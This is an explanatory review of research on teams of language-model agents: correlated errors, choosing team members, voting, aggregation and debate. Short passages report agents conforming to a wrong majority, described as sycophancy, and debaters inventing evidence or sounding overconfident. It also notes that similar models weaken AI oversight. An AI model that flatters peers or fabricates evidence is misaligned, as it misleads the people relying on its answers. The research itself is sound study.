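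Random picking is a low bar, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which compares the agreement between two models with what their accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement says little. Their measure, called CAPA, is

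(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random, using the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair. CAPA is 0 if the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 if they agree completely. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. The tests were multiple-choice, like Kim, Garg and colleagues' main datasets, and the study doesn't establish why similarity rises.

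Both papers used models that are now well behind the frontier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on judging which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors correlated at 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors correlated less, at 0.20. Three independent judges with 92% accuracy would reach 98% by majority vote. The three frontier models reached 93.3%, so voting gained them about one point. Using models from different companies didn't seem to help much, as their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

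The evidence outside right-or-wrong questions is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. But correlated errors don't have to come from shared mistakes. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 70% chance and it happens, both are off by 30 points. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that larger and newer models agree more with each other, but the newer models in its sample were also more often large and closed, so it couldn't separate the effects of size and recency. An earlier version of the paper concluded that more capable models agree more with one another but not with human readers. Further measurement showed that newer models agree more with both other models and human readers,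 at similar rates.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

The main objection to these findings is that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Goel and colleagues checked for this and found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reached a different result with data from the same two leaderboards that Kim, Garg and colleagues had used. They fitted a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty and each language model its own ability. Once they accounted for these differences, much of the correlation between language models disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

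However, their method has to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the correlation seems to vanish. When Jo and colleagues started with only OpenAI's models, the models' errors appeared almost uncorrelated. The correlation among those models reappeared as models from other companies were added. They conclude that the HELM data can't settle the matter. In the Hugging Face data, they do find shared errors that difficulty doesn't explain, and these errors cluster by developer.

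Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation among frontier models' errors barely changed. But this is a weak check, because they measured difficulty by how the small models did. The errors of small and frontier models correlated at only 0.07, so difficulty for small models barely predicts difficulty for frontier models.

Three agents that fail on the same questions can't correct one another by voting, whether they fail because the questions are hard or because they had similar training. The cause does affect what the developers should do next. A different kind of model could help if the agents share a blind spot, but not if the questions are too hard for any available model.

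Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem for the claim about capability, because they make good models appear to make the same mistakes. Suppose 3% of the answers in a two-option test's key are wrong, and two agents make independent mistakes. If each agent is truly right 67% of the time, the correlation between their marked errors is less than 0.02. If each is truly right 95% of the time, the correlation is about 0.33, because most of the errors they appear to share are on questions where both were right and the key was wrong. A rise in measured correlation with accuracy could therefore come partly from the tests. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the answers at random raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226, but they report this for their small models, which a bad key affects least. Errors caused by a wrong key also don't harm a real team, since its answers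 were right.

Even if stronger models do share a larger fraction of their errors, they have fewer errors to share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two agents with error rates p₁ and p₂ are wrong together:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The averages from Hossain and colleagues imply that two small models would both be wrong on about 16% of questions and two frontier models on about 5%, even though the frontier models are more correlated. An upgrade that large easily outweighs the loss of independence. A small upgrade, like the one from 70% to 75%, is riskier because it makes the agents much more alike and only slightly better.

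## Choosing members: accuracy against difference

Suppose a developer has twelve models and can afford to run five of them on each question. Turkmen and colleagues proved that the five most accurate models are the best choice if the models' errors are independent and the team combines their answers optimally. If the errors are correlated, a weaker model that fails on different questions from the rest of the team may add more than a stronger one that fails on the same questions.

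When agents' errors are independent, accuracy is all that matters in choosing between them. Suppose one agent is right on 80% of true-or-false questions and another on 70%. Reversing a random sixth of the first agent's answers lowers its accuracy to 70%, and the team couldn't then tell its answers from the second agent's. The team can therefore match anything it does with the weaker agent by reversing some of the stronger agent's answers, and it can only gain by leaving them alone. The argument fails when errors are correlated, because random reversals don't reproduce the weaker agent's correct answers on the particular questions its teammates get wrong.

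### What a newcomer adds

Turkmen and colleagues measure a newcomer's value in bits of information about the correct answer. If true and false are equally likely, finding out which is correct is worth one bit. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. When agent j joins a team S, the team gains

I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S).

Here Y is the correct answer, Xⱼ is the newcomer's answer and X_S is the set of answers from the existing team. Eⱼ and E_S record who is wrong. The first term is what the newcomer's answer would reveal on its own, which depends only on its accuracy. The second is a penalty for how well the team's answers already predict the newcomer's. The third is a bonus for how well the team's errors predict the newcomer's errors. (The formula assumes that the pattern of errors is the same for true and false statements. If it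 isn't, a fourth term corrects for the difference.)

It may seem odd that linked errors earn a bonus. An example with two agents, each right 75% of the time, shows how the terms work together:

| How the two agents' errors relate | Newcomer's own information | Penalty for similar answers | Bonus for linked errors | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong together | 0.19 | −1.00 | +0.81 | 0 |
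| Independent | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Never wrong together | 0.19 | 0 | +0.12 | 0.31 |

A copy of an existing member adds nothing to the team, but the penalty alone would make its value negative, so the bonus has to cancel the excess. Agents that are never wrong together are more useful than independent ones, because any answer they agree on must be right.

More information doesn't always produce more right answers. In all three cases the pair is right 75% of the time, because it can settle a disagreement only by tossing a coin. The second agent's answer helps the team judge when to be confident, but accuracy can't improve until a third agent joins.

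### Picking models one at a time

Finding the best five of twelve models by brute force means comparing 792 teams. Turkmen and colleagues use a greedy algorithm instead. It starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly picks the remaining model that would add the most to the team, until the team is full. This takes only 50 comparisons, but it may miss the best team because it never reconsiders an earlier choice.

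They tested the algorithm on MEDMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on MMLU. They turned each multiple-choice question into two statements, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, and asked the models whether each was true. They used 80% of the statements to estimate the gains and learn the combining rule, and the rest to measure the error rate.

| Team | Error on MEDMCQA (teams of five) | Error on MMLU (teams of six) |
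|---|---|---|
| Best model alone | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| Most accurate models | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Greedy choice | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| Greedy choice without the bonus term | 17.3% | 14.9% |
| All 12 or 13 models | 18.8% | 17.1% |

The four most accurate models on MEDMCQA were all from OpenAI, and their errors were closely correlated. In one run, the greedy algorithm chose the top two, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, and then models from three other companies. The last model it chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right on only 72.9% of statements, while GPT-4o, which it did not choose, was right on about 80%.

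Without the bonus term, the algorithm overvalued difference. Its second choice in the same run was Llama 3.1 8B, the least accurate of the twelve models at 66%. The five-model team the algorithm chose did slightly worse than the best model alone.

Choosing members well produced real but small gains. The greedy teams beat the best single model by 0.8 and 1.0 points, and results varied by about 0.8 points across runs and random splits of the data. Part of the advantage on MMLU came from how the teams combined their answers. Combining the six most accurate models' answers by plain majority vote instead of the learned rule reduced their error from 14.9% to 14.5%.

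On IMDB, where models judge whether film reviews are positive or negative, the choice of team made almost no difference. The models were right 91% to 96% of the time, and the average correlation between them was 0.90. With that correlation, even a team of unlimited models that each err 6% of the time would get about 5% wrong.

### Six models or six drafts from one

An agent can also combine a team's answers by writing a new one. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several models each draft an answer, then had another model, the aggregator, write a single answer from all the drafts. There can be several layers of drafting, with the models in each later layer reading the previous layer's drafts.

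Wang and colleagues built a three-layer team of six open-weight models that scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for the best of the six alone. In AlpacaEval, a model compares answers to 805 everyday instructions with answers from a version of GPT-4, so the score measures the judging model's preferences, not correctness. The researchers credited some of the gain to the variety of models. A two-layer version scored 61.3% with drafts from six different models and 56.7% with six drafts from one model.

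Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They took all six drafts from the strongest model, WizardLM-2-8x22B, and kept the same aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat. This method, called Self-MoA, scored 65.7%, while the two-layer mixture of six models scored 59.1%. Five of the mixture's six drafts came from weaker models, and its members' scores alone ranged from 53.1% down to 25.4%.

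Li, Lin and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiment had drawn its six drafts from a weaker model. The figures from Wang and colleagues support this. Their 56.7% matches the score they list for drafts by Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which scored 43.9% alone. The same list gives 63.8% for drafts by WizardLM, so repeated drafts from the best model already beat the mixture's 61.3% in the original data.

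That list also contains a case of a more capable agent making a team worse. WizardLM scored higher alone than Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, but when it replaced Qwen as the aggregator, the team's score fell from 61.3% to 52.9%. Apparently, WizardLM was good at writing answers but much worse at merging other models' answers.

Li, Lin and colleagues also tested tasks with right and wrong answers. They used three small models, each the best at one task: general knowledge, predicting what a piece of code does, or competition maths. On each task, six drafts from the best model beat all 13 mixtures they tried, leading the best mixture by 0.1 points on general knowledge, 3.8 on code and 0.8 on maths.

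This comparison assumes that the developer knows which model is best for each task. If one model had to write the drafts for all three tasks, the best model averaged 59.7%. Two of the mixtures did slightly better, at 59.9% and 60.0%, and the other eleven did worse.

### How much accuracy is difference worth?

Both sides agree that difference helps when the models are equally good. Li, Lin and colleagues compared about 70 sets of drafts per task, varying the models and the randomness of their word choice. When the drafts' average accuracy was one standard deviation higher, the final score was 2.6 to 4.7 points higher, depending on the task. The same increase in variety went with a smaller gain on every task, between 1.4 and 2.8 points.

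The error floor for very large teams gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If a model errs 15% of the time and its samples have a correlation of 0.8, the majority would be wrong 12.3% of the time even with unlimited samples. A large team of different models with a correlation of 0.4 would do equally well if each member erred 23% of the time. In this example, halving the correlation makes up for about eight points of accuracy. Small teams gain less from difference because they have fewer errors to average out.

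Experiments with models of similar quality have had mixed results. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, each scored about 66% on general knowledge. Combining three drafts from each gave 70.7% accuracy, between the results for six drafts from Qwen (69.0%) and six from Llama (71.3%). In another test, Li, Lin and colleagues started by combining 30 drafts from Qwen. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding a model five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5%.

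Chen found a clearer benefit from mixing models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, three different models beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average, and they scored higher in all 60 ways of dividing the samples. Errors correlated at 0.42 between models and 0.80 between samples from the best model. On a set of maths problems, where the correlation between models was higher, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

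The result reversed when members were not matched for accuracy. Chen tried all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models. On average, a trio's majority vote scored about 10 points below the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on a mix of easier tests.

### Two different agents against sixteen identical ones

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for difference. It tested teams of two to sixteen agents, built from three small models, on seven benchmarks. Sixteen identical agents that voted averaged 65.3% accuracy. Two agents with different models and different personas, such as "a careful logician", averaged 67.7%, and larger teams of this kind reached 76.9%. Teams whose agents differed only in model needed four agents to pass 65.3%, while teams whose agents differed only in persona needed eight.

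But the 65.3% is an average over three teams, each built from a different model. A developer who knew which model was best would use that one. The paper reports each model separately on Formal Logic, a test with 126 questions. When the agents debated, the mixture beat the best single-model team by up to 14.3 points, mostly because the single-model teams debated badly. For example, eight Qwen agents with personas scored 50.0% in a vote before the debate and 38.1% after it.

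It is fairer to compare the mixture with the best result that a single-model team achieved by voting or debate. With eight agents, the mixture scored 53.2% after debate, one question more than the best single-model team, which scored 52.4% by voting. When both kinds of team only voted, the mixture won at three of the five team sizes, by at most five questions.

Yang and colleagues also propose a way to measure how different a team's outputs are without knowing the right answers. They convert each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate the similarity of every pair. They then take the eigenvalues λ of the table of similarities, scale them to add up to 1, and calculate

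K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λ log₂ λ.

K* is roughly the number of distinct lines of reasoning. For two outputs, it is 1 if they are identical, 2 if they are unrelated and 1.22 if their similarity is 0.9. On ARC, a set of school science questions, teams of identical agents had an average K* of 1.2 and a voting accuracy of 81.3%, while the most varied teams had an average K* of 1.5 and a voting accuracy of 87.5%.

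Variety helped mainly when it occurred among right answers. Team size and type explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy across the experiments. Adding K* for the agents with right answers raised this to 39%, and then adding K* for those with wrong answers had almost no effect. Part of the link between accuracy and variety among right answers may be automatic, because a team with more right agents has more right answers that can differ. Calculating K* separately for right and wrong answers also requires an answer key, so it can't guide a team on new questions.

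A varied team can still become too large. Debating teams of GPT-4.1 mini agents with personas scored 50.8% on Formal Logic with two agents but only 42.9% with sixteen. GPT-5 mini teams improved from 34.9% to 54.8% in the same test, but their results are weak evidence about teamwork. Without personas they scored between 0% and 6%, far below random guessing, which suggests that the scoring program often failed to recognise their answers.

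### Questions that every model gets wrong

Choosing members that differ from each other can't help a vote on questions that every available model gets wrong. If b is the share of tasks that all the models fail, any rule that selects one of their answers can score at most 1 − b. Chen calls this limit the co-failure ceiling, which is the at-least-one-correct ceiling expressed in terms of shared failures. Such a rule can beat the best model by at most that model's error rate minus b.

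Chen measured b on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 130 |
| Best model | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Every model wrong (b) | 5.2% | 0% |
| Ceiling (1 − b) | 94.8% | 100% |
| Possible gain over the best model | 11.2 points | 15.4 points |

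The best models did about equally well on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. On nearly a third of the MATH-500 questions that the best model got wrong, every other model was wrong too, so no selection rule could have corrected those errors. But on GPQA-Diamond, at least one other model was right whenever the best model was wrong.

The perfect ceiling on GPQA-Diamond is probably partly due to lucky guesses. Chen also asked 79 of the questions without answer options, and the ceiling on those fell to 87.3%.

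Pairwise correlations don't determine b, so developers have to grade all the candidates on the same questions and count how often they all fail. They can do this before building a team. If the possible gain is smaller than the added cost, a vote or other selection rule isn't worth building.

A large possible gain may still be out of reach. Chen tested several routers, which read a question and choose one model to answer it. On a mix of easier tests, perfect choices among 15 models would have scored 4.4 points above the best model. One trained router gained half a point, which could have been chance, and two more sophisticated ones did worse than always using the best model. When Chen gave GPT-5 mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, it picked the overall best model every time. It seems hard to tell from a question's wording which model will get it right. A judge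 that reads the models' answers before choosing has more to go on.

### Writing an answer that no member gave

The co-failure ceiling doesn't apply to a rule that writes a new answer. Suppose one agent sets up a maths problem correctly but makes an arithmetic mistake, while another uses the wrong equation but calculates correctly. Both final answers are wrong, so a vote between them can't produce the right one. An aggregator that reads their working could take the equation from the first and the method of calculation from the second.

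Wang and colleagues found signs of this on AlpacaEval. An aggregator that wrote a new answer did significantly better than one that only picked the best draft. In one example, a user asked how to become an author. The judge scored the six drafts between 0 and 0.16 out of 1. The aggregator combined points from several of them, and its answer scored 0.33.

Combining drafts improves advice of this kind more easily than it improves a maths answer, since each draft can contribute a useful point. On a set of competition maths problems, the best of the six models alone was right 54.4% of the time, and the best aggregator reached 58.4% after reading all six models' answers. The higher score doesn't show that the aggregator solved any problem that all six had missed.

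An aggregator can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. On the code task that Li, Lin and colleagues used, the best model alone was right 49.5% of the time. Ten of the 13 mixtures included drafts from that model, but a model weaker at this task wrote the final answers. The best mixture scored 47.0%.

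## Dilution: the best member outvoted or talked round

A team can give a wrong answer even when one of its members has the right one. Dilution occurs when the team's method of combining answers gives too little weight to a better member's answer. In a vote, weaker members can outnumber the best one. In a discussion, they can persuade it to abandon a right answer, or hear the right answer and still keep their own wrong ones.

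### A 90% agent joined by two 70% agents

Suppose an agent is right on 90% of true-or-false questions, and developers add two agents that are each right on 70%. If all errors are independent and the team decides by majority vote, it is right on only 86.8%. The added agents change the result only when both disagree with the best agent. They overturn a right answer on 8.1% of all questions (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3) and a wrong answer on 4.9% (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7), so adding them lowers accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

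A weighted vote avoids this loss. If errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a vote from an agent with accuracy p multiplies the odds of its answer by p/(1 − p). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the best rule gives each agent a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

and picks the answer with the larger total. This is log-odds weighting. The 90% agent has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have 1.69 between them, so they can never outvote it. The team is back at 90%, though it has gained nothing from the newcomers. Even when both disagree with the best agent, it is still right 62% of the time.

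More newcomers do help, and under equal votes they eventually make up for the initial loss:

| 70% agents added | Accuracy with equal votes | Accuracy with log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 91.1% | 93.2% |

More accurate newcomers would also help. With equal votes, adding two agents that are each right 75% of the time would leave the team as accurate as its best agent alone, because the newcomers' odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, the same as the best agent's.

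Log-odds weights work only if the developers know each agent's accuracy and the agents' errors are independent. Three identical copies of a 70% agent would have a combined weight of 2.54, enough to outvote the 90% agent whenever they disagreed with it, so the team would score 70%. Equal votes have the same weakness. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu, who call this the "tyranny of the majority".

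Few debate systems weight their agents' votes. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) found that 46.4% of systems settled on an answer by majority vote, 20.6% by consensus and 5.2% by weighted vote. If nobody has measured the agents' accuracy, a system can weight each vote by the agent's stated confidence instead. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which calibrated confidence, adjusted to match how often agents are right, worked slightly better than raw confidence or equal votes.

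### One expert and three non-experts

Pappu and colleagues used three ranking tasks from psychology to test whether an expert can solve the weighting problem by explaining in discussion why it is right. In two of the tasks, teams rank 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht, and the researchers scored the answers against rankings by NASA and the US Coast Guard. In the third, teams rank four candidates for student president. The information everyone shares points to the wrong candidate, so the team also needs facts that only some members have.

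Each team had four agents built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or both, and one agent received all the expert information. The agents first ranked the items alone, then talked for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each then gave a final ranking, and the team's answer was the majority vote. In some runs the researchers told the team which agent was the expert and instructed the others to start from its ranking and avoid averaging.

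The score is the total number of places by which items are out of position, so lower is better:

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert hidden | Team, expert revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Yacht survival | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Telling the teams who the expert was made a clear difference only on the student president task. On the survival tasks, the teams had more trouble using the expert's knowledge than finding out who had it.

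To see what went wrong, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the behaviour in 30 conversations per task. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of its labels. In one conversation on the moon task, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because spacesuits already control temperature. A teammate acknowledged the argument and then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams whose non-experts compromised more fell further short of the expert, with correlations of 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on the student president task. The shortfall was smaller in teams whose non-experts deferred more (−0.44 and −0.68). The yacht task showed the same pattern, but those results could have been due to chance.

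A separate test of instructions supports the idea that compromise caused the losses, which these correlations alone don't prove. An automated search for better wording cut the team's error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The best instructions told agents that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly, which left them little to discuss.

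Larger teams tended to fall further behind their expert even when they knew who the expert was. The correlation between team size and the gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 across the three tasks, with the expert hidden or revealed. But these runs added only non-experts and used older, cheaper models, so they don't show that a team of current frontier models gets worse as it grows. The sabotage test, in which one bad agent did little damage, is also limited because it had only three runs per condition.

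### Five benchmarks, two reference points

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models on five benchmarks, with 100 questions from each. Most of these teams included stronger models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, and no agent received special information.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team after discussion | Team told who the expert is | Best member | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
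| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

The headline gap of 41.1%, on Humanity's Last Exam, is measured from the ceiling. On four of the five benchmarks, including that one, the team scored within two points of its best member, too small a difference to show which was better with 100 questions. On the fifth, MATH-500, the team scored 10.5 points below GPT-4o-mini, which scored 14 points above the next-best member and at least 36 points above the other two.

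Discussion also beat a plain vote among the same models on every benchmark, and on Humanity's Last Exam it doubled the vote's score. GPT-5 scored 29% alone on that exam and its teammates 12.5% to 15%, so they outvoted many of its correct answers. Discussion recovered a good share of them.

Teams told which agent was the expert beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks, but no real team would have that help. The researchers chose the expert separately for each question, and whenever at least one agent had answered correctly, they named one that had. A team that always copied the named agent would have got all of those questions right, yet on Humanity's Last Exam the team scored 11.5 points below that ceiling. This shortfall is clearer evidence of dilution than the headline figure, because the right answer was available and the team had been told which agent gave it.

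### Debate against a plain vote

The advantage of discussion over voting in those teams is unusual. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two methods using five copies of one small model on seven benchmarks. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%. A vote among five copies reached 76.9%, while debate reached 73.8% after two rounds and fell to 70.5% after five. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote scored 72.4% and the two-round debate 69.3%.

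Much of Qwen's gap came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote scored 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote stayed 2.5 points ahead even without arithmetic. Debate seldom improved much on a vote, and on some tasks it was far less accurate.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. In each round it sees every agent's answer, including its own, and adds one to the matching count for each. If five agents start with these counts, three of their answers will be right on average, so the new counts will average 9 and 6, which is still 60%. An agent's chance of giving the right answer is therefore a martingale, meaning that its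 expected value after the next round equals its current value. In this model, some debates move towards the right answer and others away from it, but debate doesn't change accuracy on average.

A debate can hurt the team even if it leaves each agent as accurate as before. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time reach 68.3% by majority vote. If discussion brings them into full agreement without favouring the truth, each is still right 60% of the time, but the team's accuracy falls to 60% because the agents now all make the same errors and a vote can't correct them.

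The result for individual agents assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of those it listens to, which isn't true of an expert among weaker agents. Suppose one agent has counts of 9 and 1 and two others have 7 and 3. After one round, the expert's expected belief in the right answer falls from 90% to 86.9%, while the others' rises from 70% to 71.5%. The average stays at 76.7% because the expert loses as much as the other two gain together.

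Debate can do better if it favors right answers over wrong ones. Choi and colleagues locked in every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, which raised accuracy in a five-round debate on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method requires the answer key. In a practical version, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers. That raised the two-round average from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

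The agents' confidence might provide the missing signal. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that, in a version of the same model, expected belief in the right answer rises if agents express more confidence when they are right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a theorem by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial vote under certain conditions. These results are compatible with the martingale result because they start from different assumptions.

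### Right agents that change their minds

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each team took three benchmarks, and accuracy fell after debate in 21 of the 30 cases. Many of the changes were small, and some teams improved. For example, the team with one of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU after debate.

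One team shows both forms of dilution. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% on MMLU alone. When it joined two Mistral agents, which scored 34.0% alone, the team scored 65.8% by vote and 58.8% after two rounds of debate.

Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, but the number of harmful changes didn't fall noticeably, and in many cases it rose.

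Counting changed answers can mislead, however, because an agent may change its answer without any influence from the others. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five GPT-4o agents on 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions where the agents disagreed. When the agents reconsidered alone, they changed 37% of their answers. When an agent kept its answer after reconsidering alone, it still switched to another agent's answer 29% of the time after seeing the others' choices. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

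An agent that starts out wrong also can't correct itself by copying if no other agent is right, and about half the wrong agents that kept their answers had no correct peer. Among agents with similar support for their initial answers, Hao and colleagues found that wrong agents with a correct peer switched to the right answer 33% of the time, while right agents switched to a wrong one 24% of the time. So the agents favoured correct answers somewhat when one was available.

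They favoured numbers much more. In another test, the researchers controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer:

| Peers giving the right answer | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

A lone expert is in the second row. Its right answer seldom persuades anyone as long as the other three agree on something else.

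Over all 4,900 questions in the study, voting after debate scored 77.35%, the same as voting after each agent had reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate changed 107 of the team's answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

It is still unclear why agents conform. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) treats conformity as a form of sycophancy, in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its job in the debate. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable contributes, but they didn't compare trained models with versions without this training. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) separates conformity from two other ways that messages lower accuracy in teams of identical models. The added context itself can impair reasoning, and the procedure for reaching a consensus can fail. Which of the three matters most depends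 on the model.

### When a debate is worth having

Debate beats a vote if it rescues more right answers than it spoils. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, write the gain as

H × R + M × I − V × L.

V is the share of questions the vote gets right, H the share where the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and M the share where every agent is wrong. Debate corrects H questions at rate R and M questions at rate I, and it spoils answers the vote had right at rate L. Suppose the vote gets 70 questions in 100 right, and only a minority of agents is right on another 15. A debate that corrects 40% of those 15 gains six questions, but it loses all six if it also spoils about 9% of the 70. A capable team has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct, so even a low spoiling rate can cancel the gain.

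Newer models may be better at this. Zhao and colleagues found that debate offered little gain over voting with Qwen2.5-3B but a persistent one with Qwen3-4B. Debates among four Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% on eight tests, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers using a similar amount of computation. However, 2.5 points of that 3.2-point lead came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where accuracy was 30% with voting and 50% with debate.

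The rules of the debate matter too. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's work. They scored each pair with F2, which combines the share of errors the pair finds and the share of its alarms that are correct, with more weight on the first.

| Partner for GPT-4o-mini (81.0 alone) | Partner alone | Debaters seek consensus | Debaters compete to persuade a judge | Debaters help a judge find the truth |
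|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.3 | 82.1 | 62.1 | 83.5 |
| Mistral Small | 62.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 | 79.4 |

In the last arrangement, debaters quote evidence, point out weaknesses in their own claims and add what the other has missed. With a partner of similar ability, this beat the better model working alone. With the much weaker partner, it recovered more than half of what the consensus-seeking debate had lost, but GPT-4o-mini would still have done better alone. Competitive debate did worst with either partner. Chen and colleagues found that competing debaters often invented evidence or sounded overconfident.

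### The Flag Game

The agents in these debates all saw the same question. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) studied groups whose members each held a different piece of the evidence. The researchers hid one of 28 national flags and gave each agent a random crop covering a sixteenth of it. The agents then told one another their guesses and reasons, one pair at a time. In groups of 4 to 128 copies of GPT-4o, accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then declined.

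Shaw presents this peak as a warning to businesses in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, an article for NTT Research, where the two researchers work. Shaw adds that the number 16 is specific to this task, model and way of communicating. "Accuracy" here means the average share of agents that ended on the right country, not how often the group's most popular answer was right.

The ranges come from using different cut-offs for what counts as a consensus or a split. In the remaining runs, opinion was more scattered.

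| Agents | Consensus on the right country | Consensus on a wrong country | Split between rival camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

Groups of 16 agents agreed on the right country no more often than groups of 4, but they agreed on a wrong one far less often. Beyond 16 agents, right consensus became less common and splits more common. With about 40 runs per size, the drop from 16 agents to 128 is roughly five runs, so it's uncertain exactly where the peak lies. The groups of 128 were safer in one respect, since they never agreed on a wrong country.

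Pavlova and Tanaka trace the splits to misleading evidence. A red-and-white crop of Yemen's flag, for example, looks like Austria's. In one version of their mathematical model, about 29% of crops point firmly to the true country and 16% point firmly to a rival. In a group of four, there is then a 25% chance that no agent has a crop pointing firmly to the true country, and a 50% chance that none has one pointing firmly to the rival. In a group of 16, these chances fall to 0.4% and 6%. Large groups therefore nearly always contain agents that hold firm on each side, and the undecided agents split between the two sides.

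This alone doesn't explain why accuracy peaks. With a fixed mix of crops, the model's average accuracy has no peak. A peak appeared only when the researchers averaged over the mixes in their actual runs, and it was at 32 agents instead of 16.

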